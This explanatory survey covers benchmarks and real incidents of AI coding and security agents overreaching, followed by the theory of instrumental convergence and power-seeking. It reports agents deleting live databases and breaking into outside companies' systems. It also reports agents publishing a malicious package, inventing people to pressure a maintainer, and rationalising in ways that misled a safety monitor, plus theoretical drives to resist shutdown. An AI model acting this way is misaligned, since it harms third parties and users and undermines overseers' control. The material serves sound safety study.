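An agent has more reason to break a stated limit when the limit blocks its goal. For *ScopeBench*, Caldwell (2026) wrote 30 security-testing tasks in which an agent can reach the goal only by leaving its assigned scope, so the right outcome is to stop without reaching it. Unlike the clean-up request, these tasks reward an agent for leaving the scope. Eight models, all run in the same harness, stayed within scope between 34.4% and 86.7% of the time.

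### Naming the object

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* tests vagueness more systematically. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting an old code branch or silencing an alert. For each job, the tools, the surroundings and the one correct action stay the same while the wording varies in three ways:

- how clearly the user states the action (four levels);
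- how precisely the user identifies the object, from a full unique name down to something like "the old one" (four levels);
- the *blast radius*, meaning how far the consequences of a mistake would spread and how hard they would be to undo (two levels).

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each job and 2,208 prompts in total. A run is a safe success if the agent takes only the correct action. It crosses a boundary if the agent touches the wrong object or does something broader or more destructive than the job needs.

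| Harness and model | Agent acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, as a share of runs where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex 5.1 mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex 5.1 mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |

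According to the paper's abstract, agents crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, but those figures count only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3%. The choice of measure affects how agents compare. DeepSeek V4 had the most boundary crossings and the most safe successes because it acted far more often than the others, but when it did act, it was about as reliable as most of them.

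Among runs where the agent acted, the precision of the object made the most difference.

| Outcome when the agent acted | Object named exactly | Object named most vaguely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Broader than the job needed | 31.4% | 87.0% |

(The last two can occur in the same run.) Vagueness about the action reduced safe success less, from 50.9% with the clearest wording to 29.4% with the vaguest, presumably because an agent that knows which object the user means can often infer what to do with it.

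The drop to 8.6% is partly due to the test's design. If "the old one" fits several objects and only one counts as correct, an agent that acts will usually be wrong, however capable it is. How often agents acted is a better measure of their judgement. They acted in 70.9% of runs when the object was named exactly and 59.5% when the wording was vaguest. These pooled figures give extra weight to DeepSeek V4. At the vaguest level, individual combinations ranged from 36.4% to 81.3%, so some agents held back much more than others.

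Even when the prompt gave an exact name, about a third of the agents' actions were not safe successes, though some of those prompts were vague about the action. The benchmark also credits only one correct action per job, and its makers concede that an agent may sometimes have taken a defensible alternative. In the folder example, a strict scorer could penalize an agent for archiving scratch.tmp instead of deleting it, though few users would mind.

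### When a mistake would spread

Higher stakes hardly changed how readily agents acted in UnderSpecBench. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the prompt described a contained setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Explicit refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. The share of actions that were safe successes was also nearly the same, at 42.4% in the contained setting and 43.0% in the shared one.

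The comparison has only two levels, which differ only in the prompt, so an agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same files and services in both. Still, an agent that took the prompt at face value should have been more careful, and there was little sign of this in any of the five combinations. Tomašev and colleagues want to limit agents more tightly where mistakes are severe or irreversible. These results suggest that the principal or the harness would have to impose those tighter limits, because the agents did not do so themselves.

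The kind of object also matters. Some jobs change one self-contained thing, such as a branch, a ticket or a build file, while others go through a mechanism that many services share, such as the rules that route traffic, raise alerts or set quotas. An agent may pick the right alert to silence but use the wrong method, editing a rule that covers every service and so silencing alerts that other teams rely on.

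In the seven groups of jobs on self-contained objects, agents went beyond what the job needed in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Safe success rates in the last two groups were only 16.6% and 12.6%. The exact value of 77.2% deserves little weight because it rests on a handful of jobs (the paper lists seven in one place and counts three in another). But the gap between self-contained objects and shared mechanisms is wide enough to be useful to a principal, who can usually tell in advance whether a job involves a shared mechanism, even without knowing which mistake the agent will make.

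### Harness or model

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, and either could cause overreach. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in four harnesses.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

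They describe Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as permissive and OpenHands as a harness that asks before continuing. The permissive harnesses had overreach rates of 5.4 to 27.7%, compared with 0.2 to 4.5% for OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks (74.8%, compared with 69.9 to 73.5%), so the agents did not need to overreach to complete their tasks.

The reason OpenHands did better is less clear. Qu and colleagues switched off approval requests in every harness, including the confirmation mode in OpenHands, so no person ever refused a command. Agents that often stopped to ask an absent user whether to continue would probably have finished fewer tasks, but the agents in OpenHands finished more. The difference may lie in the instructions and tools that each harness gives the model.

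Two details of the data affect the size of the gap but not its direction. In a repeat of the experiment, the category with the false alarms produced rates of 56 to 73% in the permissive harnesses and zero in OpenHands. Without that category, Claude Code's average in the repeat falls from 12.4% to about 10.5%, still far above the 2.3% for OpenHands. The highest figure in the table, 27.7%, is also less reliable than the others. According to the published results, 8.8% of those runs triggered at least one critical trap, which would be 44 of the 500 runs, but the total number of critical traps triggered is only 14.

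A follow-up by much of the same team, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, compared four harnesses with five models. Each of the 20 combinations had 500 runs, and agents overreached in 19.5% of the 10,000. The rates ran from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. A statistical model divided the variation among the combinations into three parts:

| Source of the variation | Share |
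|---|---|
| Harness | 56.1% |
| Model | 20.8% |
| Particular pairings of harness and model | 23.1% |

The harness's apparent importance depends almost entirely on OpenHands, which averaged 36.2%, while the other three harnesses averaged between 11.2% and 16.1%. When the calculation is repeated on the published rates without OpenHands, the harness accounts for only about 9% of the variation and the model for more than half. The pairing of model and harness still matters. MiniMax M2 overreached in 23.2% of runs in Claude Code and 6.8% in Gemini CLI, while GLM-5 overreached less in Claude Code (8.0%) than in Gemini CLI (15.0%).

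OpenHands also went from the best harness to the worst. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% in the first benchmark to 42.8% in SNARE. A new scoring rule probably explains much of this. Besides the traps, SNARE counts any file that the agent adds or removes without being asked, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this includes changes a user would have accepted. A harness whose agents often leave a test script behind would look very overeager under this rule. In the 16 combinations with enough data to plot, the traps alone caught an average of only 1.6 to 6.5% of runs at any stage, so most of the 19.5% seems to come from the file rule.

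SNARE is also designed to provoke overreach. The software directs some of its runs to the kinds of scenario in which an agent has already overreached most often. It then adds pressure or temptation, such as a demo in five minutes or a file full of passwords. A reasonable agent could take one of the added phrases, "Feel free to clean up anything else", as permission. The overall rate of overreach is therefore weak evidence of how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

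In some SNARE scenarios, nearly every agent fails, whatever the harness. In one, the user asks the agent to move a database to a new format. The folder contains live passwords, which the agent can use by referring to them by name. Agents in all four harnesses instead copied the passwords into a file they wrote, where anyone who received the file could read them. The user had asked the agents to reuse the existing settings, so using the passwords may have been defensible, but they did not need to copy the passwords out.

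In UnderSpecBench, the effect of the harness also depends on the model. Codex 5.1 mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking. Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its harnesses, and DeepSeek V4 almost never asked. On present evidence, a rate measured with one harness or model can't be assumed to hold for another combination, and it is too strong to conclude that the harness matters most.

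### What the newest models do

UnderSpecBench used small or older models, and the models in the two studies by Qu and colleagues are also some way behind the best now available. Newer models are more capable, which might make them better at spotting limits or at finding ways around them.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where an agent completes a harmless task and causes damage on the way. They took 200 coding tasks and had a model reword each one slightly, by leaving something unsaid or by giving the agent more discretion over unforeseen problems. If an agent from an earlier generation completed the task and did the damage, they kept the case. If not, the model reworded the task again, up to five times. They chose the 150 of 1,046 cases that two AI judges rated highest, then ran four stronger models on them.

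| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and numbers the lines. The reworded request adds that running the script twice must not append the same lines again. The agent met this condition by emptying the source file after copying it. The output was correct, but the user lost the contents of a file they had not asked the agent to change.

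The benchmark's tasks were selected because they had already led an earlier model to cause harm, so the average harm rate of 58.2% can't be taken as the rate in ordinary work. Human reviewers also rejected 4 of a sample of 25 tasks as unrealistic, wrongly scored, or harmful only in a way the user might have expected. Still, the results show that the same small changes in wording often lead stronger models to cause harm too. They also show that a completion score is a poor guide to how much harm an agent does, since Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score and did the most damage.

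Another way to avoid artificial traps is to start from reported incidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt such incidents in isolated environments and paired nearly every one with a control that kept the task but removed the suspected hazard. In ten reconstructions, the original agent had acted on the wrong object, such as a live database instead of a test copy. Five recent models from four companies repeated the harm in 17 to 21% of runs, and none caused it in the controls. This is better evidence than a raw failure rate, because the controls show that the task alone did not lead the agents to do damage.

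In the same study, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 reconstructions of all kinds that it could complete, compared with 15 to 35% for the five other models on the same set. The comparison covers only part of the collection because a safety filter blocked 30 other reconstructions and a set-up error removed 15.

The largest reported improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tasks involved email, web browsing, project management and similar software, with ambiguous instructions and objects that were easy to confuse, but each could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an outcome the user had not wanted in 18.8% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. The rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. In tests for unauthorised transactions, the rate fell from 38.0% to 6.8%.

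OpenAI also ran the tests with a written policy, included by default for users, that told the model when to get the user's approval. The policy cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, the older model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, the newer one, whose rate was already low. The effect of the policy therefore depends on the model, and the difference between the models depends on whether the policy is used.

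OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow such a policy, so improvement on tests of this kind should be expected. A simulation of over 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks provides more realistic evidence. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on matched tasks, and OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave an automated process broader permissions than its job required.

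## Incidents in which agents chose harmful means

People who design tests for coding agents put traps in their tests. In 2025 and 2026, agents also did damage, or tried to, in situations where nobody had set a trap.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin wanted a working app and left nearly all of the method to the agent, but he had declared a freeze, during which it was to change nothing without his permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. His public posts from those days are the main first-hand account.

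Lemkin had stated the limit, but nothing enforced it. The agent worked directly on the live database, and its commands took effect immediately. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent in the tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. It had no instructions for handling such a problem. It chose to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The agent assumed that the volume belonged to the test environment, but it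 held the live database and its backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions, and Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation. A backup stored elsewhere would have made the mistake much less serious.

Afterwards, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. These confessions are weak evidence of what caused the incidents, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

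### Security tests that reached real companies

Anthropic has studied a group of incidents in much more detail. They took place in "capture-the-flag" exercises, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test and entered another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six of those runs. In each, the prompt set the goal of finding the flag but prescribed no method and put no limits on where to look. The prompt also said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, which was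 wrong because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment. Anthropic's first search had missed some runs, so it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The only other case as severe was a fourth incident, which Anthropic had found in August. The four incidents comprise seven runs that each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

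| Model | How the exercise led outside | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag from the intended target | Entered the systems of a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The apparent solution led through PyPI, a public library of Python software | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems ran, then used leaked credentials to enter a security firm's database | The session timed out |
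| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |

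In all four cases the task was to attack a computer, and the model overreached in its choice of target. It had no list of the systems it could attack. Anthropic suggested in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents, and later tested the idea on Mythos 5 by replaying its run from points near its harmful actions. With no reminder of scope, none of the replays stopped. With a reminder immediately before the model's next step, 90% stopped, but only 40% did if the model had taken three more steps since reading it. The reminder's effect therefore weakens within a few steps, and a run may have nearly two thousand.

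In two of the incidents, the agent also had no way to quit. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the exercise before or during its search for other targets. The research model had no command for quitting, so Anthropic reran the exercise from the point when its target went down, this time telling the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. It gave up within four turns in every rerun.

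### The model that stopped

In its July report, Anthropic was somewhat reassured by the research model, the newest of the three models in the incidents it then knew about. That model realised that its target was real and stopped on its own, which Anthropic called the behaviour it most wanted to see. But Anthropic warned that three uncontrolled cases could not establish a trend.

The reruns showed that the warning was justified. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. It never backed off when the company's name was fictitious, but always did when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real.

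A low rate of stopping over ten actions could still mean that the model would stop fairly soon. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But the chances may not be independent, because a model that has explained away the evidence once may keep doing so. Anthropic does not know which description is closer to the truth. Even in the best outcome of the four, the research model had been attacking other people's machines for more than 400 actions before it stopped.

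### A British test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in July 2026 under different conditions. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had set seven models a hard security challenge in a simulated network, across 122 runs. This time AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to leave real people and systems alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

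In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

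In some runs, errors in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks this made overreach more likely. But the agent also overstepped in other runs, where it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

### Containment, false beliefs and biased reasoning

Anthropic first blamed failed containment. In July it described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", since the models had been misinformed about the internet and had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion. By September it also blamed the models' biased reasoning, which favoured whatever interpretation let the task continue, and their recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue when the task might cause harm. It also regretted having inferred what the models believed from what they wrote about their beliefs.

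Containment was clearly necessary, because agents with no route to the internet could not have harmed any of these outsiders. But open access doesn't explain why some agents misused it, since 112 of AISI's 122 runs had the same access and stayed within scope.

A false belief about the setting explains some incidents better than others. Opus 4.7 wrote that it was looking at a real company's website and real users, so it had no illusion on that point. Its mistake concerned permission. Asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of samples, but when asked who had given it, it conceded every time that nobody had. Anthropic then changed the evidence in the transcript and counted how often the model took any action against the company:

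| Evidence added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These results suggest that Opus 4.7 would have respected a limit it knew about but did not look for one. In the reruns, it questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

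Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. Early in its run, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet around it was simulated. To test whether the evidence supported this conclusion, Anthropic showed each result from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run.

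That gap probably exaggerates the bias. The prompt told the original model that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to discount signs that it did, and the fresh copies had not read the prompt. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompt and strengthening the signs. At the point where Mythos 5 was committing to the upload, the stronger signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

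Anthropic reads this as a sign that awareness of possible harm did not deter the model. A more innocent reading is that Mythos 5 may have mentioned possible harm more often while still thinking it unlikely. When the researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in only 17% of the reruns with stronger signs, compared with 10% without them. It also dropped the original plan in every rerun where a line of output stated that the host was on the public internet, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

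In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Across all the cases where it admitted some risk and was then asked this question, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Even if the model sincerely believed it was probably in a simulation, a 5% chance of attacking a stranger's computers is a good reason to stop when the only gain is a flag in an exercise. The evidence for recklessness is therefore stronger than the evidence for dishonesty, which rests mostly on small effects and on tools for reading a model's internal states that Anthropic calls inconclusive.

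In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar faults to a lesser degree. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so the misunderstanding with Irregular cannot explain what happened in AISI's test.

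An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead whoever checks its actions. When Anthropic ran a language-model monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed. The monitor, like the model, had accepted the argument that everything was simulated. But in the case of the research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written down the harm it noticed, so hiding the reasoning from monitors can also cause them to miss incidents.

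### How much depends on training

Different models behaved differently in the same situation, which suggests that an agent's disposition is part of the cause. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

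Anthropic also has a partial explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. It had trained two versions, one of them with tasks that contained a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because its employees found it much more usable and the safety tests showed only a small difference. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

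The newer models may have improved less than the simulation suggests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave well because it expects examiners to be watching, or badly because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake.

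Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. AISI's work is a partial check on that evidence. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI also planned a review by METR.

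### Estimating risk from rare events

In June 2026, METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR grades each case on separate scales for overreach and deception. Both scales have four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, higher tiers cover agents that got around routine security or monitoring, and the top tier covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt at shutdown. Within a tier, the overreach score depends on how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing.

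Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The catalogue shows what kinds of incidents happen and how bad they get, but it can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the 44 cases came from. It also can't be used to rank companies, because 21 of the cases came from Anthropic's published safety documents, which may mean only that Anthropic publishes more. An accident like the one at PocketOS might not qualify for the catalogue, since the agent apparently misjudged what it was deleting.

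The cybersecurity tests do come with totals, but these give wildly different rates. Anthropic's July review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found them in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times as often. The two figures are compatible once one separates opportunity from behaviour:

rate of incidents = share of runs with an opportunity × share of those in which the agent takes it

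All of AISI's runs combined open internet access with a hard task. Anthropic chose its 141,006 runs because Claude could have reached the internet in them, but probably few also had a target that the model could not reach or a real company with a matching name. Dividing seven runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider scan would give an even lower rate, but it would be even less meaningful because many of those agents never had a chance to attack anyone.

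The runs are not independent either. Four of Anthropic's seven were the same exercise and hit the same company. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but one agent's conduct could spread to the next, so the true difference between the models is less certain than the percentages suggest.

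A count of zero is also weaker evidence of safety than one might hope. The other five models in AISI's test had no incidents in 44 runs between them. If those runs were independent and all five models had the same rate of overreach, a rate of almost 7% would still produce no incidents one time in twenty. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is reassuring about METR's tests, but the scan could have missed incidents, as Anthropic's first search missed one. Two of the organisations affected in Anthropic's cases had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

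Small numbers are especially poor evidence of severity. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to security firms that install new software in isolation to inspect it. PyPI removed the package within an hour. If an ordinary business had installed it first, the same decision could have done far more harm, and there is no sign in the run that the model would have chosen differently.

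The incidents show that capable agents will sometimes choose harmful means without anyone asking them to, and that this is more likely when a task is blocked, when no scope is stated and when the agent has no way to give up. A principal who knows how often those conditions arise in their own work can estimate the risk better than by using any overall rate. Even a rate of 1 in 23,500 would mean about 43 incidents in a million comparable runs.

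## Gaining resources and access as a step towards the goal

Some of the agents in these incidents did harm with access that nobody had meant to give them. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a key it had found in an unrelated file, and Mythos 5 got into a security firm's database with leaked credentials. Nobody had told either agent to collect keys or passwords. Obtaining them was an *instrumental subgoal*, something an agent pursues because it helps with the goal.

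Nearly every plan contains subgoals, and most are harmless. For example, an assistant has to list the files in a folder before cleaning it up. AI researchers worry about subgoals that would help with almost any goal, because an agent might pursue them whatever its principal asked for.

### Subgoals that fit almost any goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless their designers counteract them. The main example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that cares only about playing chess. It would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and take computing time and energy from others. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that such a system could get resources by trade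 as well as by theft, and information by spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because these would raise their chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning and information, better technology, and resources. Philosophers dispute some of the items. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Bostrom also attaches conditions that people often leave out when they repeat the thesis. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and an agent that can't acquire resources easily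 may find that they are not worth the effort.

For a tool-using agent, the resources in question are mostly money, computing power, data and login details. Gaining one of these is different from spending a budget. In the formula for residual discretion, D = G \ (X ∪ I), G is the set of plans the agent could achieve the goal with, given its tools. If the pension fund lets its trading program spend $500 on market data, every way of spending the $500 is already in G. If the program opens a line of credit, G grows, and the fund did not have the new plans in mind when it wrote the limits in X. The line of credit may also still be open after the program has sold the shares. (The distinction can blur, since market data is a resource too. But the fund agreed to that purchase.)

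### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this claim informally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of it for agents that always choose the best course of action in a world with a finite number of states. The agent's goal is a list of rewards, one for each state.

Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor with three rooms, where it has to pick one room and stay there. Its goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so the time it spends in the corridor doesn't count. If the four end states are equally likely to be the best one, the robot should take the corridor in three cases out of four.

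The theorem does not depend on that assumption of equal likelihood. Suppose a goal gives shutdown a reward of 10 and the rooms 3, 2 and 1. A robot with this goal shuts itself down. Shuffling the four numbers among the four end states in every possible way gives 24 goals. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and a room does in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same split, so the goals that favour the corridor always outnumber those that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues mean this kind of majority when they write that "most" goals favour keeping options open, and they compare it to a vote among the shuffled versions of a goal.

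The general result needs two conditions:

- **A copy.** By swapping states in pairs, one can turn every long-run outcome on the smaller side into an outcome on the larger side. In the example, swapping shutdown with the first room does this.
- **Separation.** The outcomes on the two sides share no states with any other outcome that could be the best one for some goal. Otherwise a swap that helps one side could change the agent's other options too.

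If the larger side also has an extra outcome that would be uniquely best for some goal, as the second and third rooms would be, the smaller side can't tie the vote. These conditions cover agents that care about their average reward. A second theorem covers agents that prefer their rewards sooner, but it requires whole paths to match, including their timing. The fork does not qualify, because the robot needs one more step to reach a room than to reach shutdown.

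Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible goals, of how well the agent could do from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient the agent is. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next step. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

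Power here means only the ability to achieve goals, which an agent can have without controlling anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that highly patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet understand when power-seeking takes power away from other agents.

More power doesn't always make an action the better choice either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, includes a small world in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. For two thirds of random goals, the second action is the right one, so an agent that takes the first to gain power usually serves its goal less well. Power measures how well the agent does on average across goals, so an option that is occasionally much better can have more power even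 if it is usually slightly worse.

### When people choose the goal

One objection is that people choose an AI agent's goal for a reason, not by shuffling rewards. It doesn't help the office worker, who wants a tidy folder, to know that most rearrangements of that goal would favour taking the administrator's password. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they weight every shuffled goal equally, although some goals are likelier than others and designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that it may still be hard to find a goal that gives the agent no reason to seek power in harmful ways.

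Thorstad (2026) extends the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling these values would favour robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad is lucky not to be a robber, or could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways to shuffle the values that favour crime, without making crime more likely. Whether an AI system could easily have ended up with a shuffled goal depends on how its developers trained it, which the theorem doesn't model.

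Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how one describes the world. His example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, then nine of the twelve end states at the fork lie on the shutdown side, and three quarters of goals favour shutdown. If the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, designers could remove the danger by adding Dreamland. It is more plausible that a sensible agent would treat the Dreamland states as equivalent to being off, because a goal depends on real differences between outcomes and not on how many states a modeller has drawn. In that case, counting states is not a good guide to what the agent will do.

 

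Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, instead grants that the agent's goals are random. Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one because trying takes time and may fail. In a one-off choice between two options, random goals are equally likely to favour either. But when choices come in sequence, Gallow finds a bias towards options that allow more choices later, for much the same reason that the robot tends to take the corridor.

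But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random goals will probably play, because that path contains more choices. However, Gallow's model contains nothing that works like money, so the lack of a bias towards money is unsurprising. If a resource is something that opens up further options with little sacrifice, Gallow's own result implies that an agent with random goals has some reason to want it.

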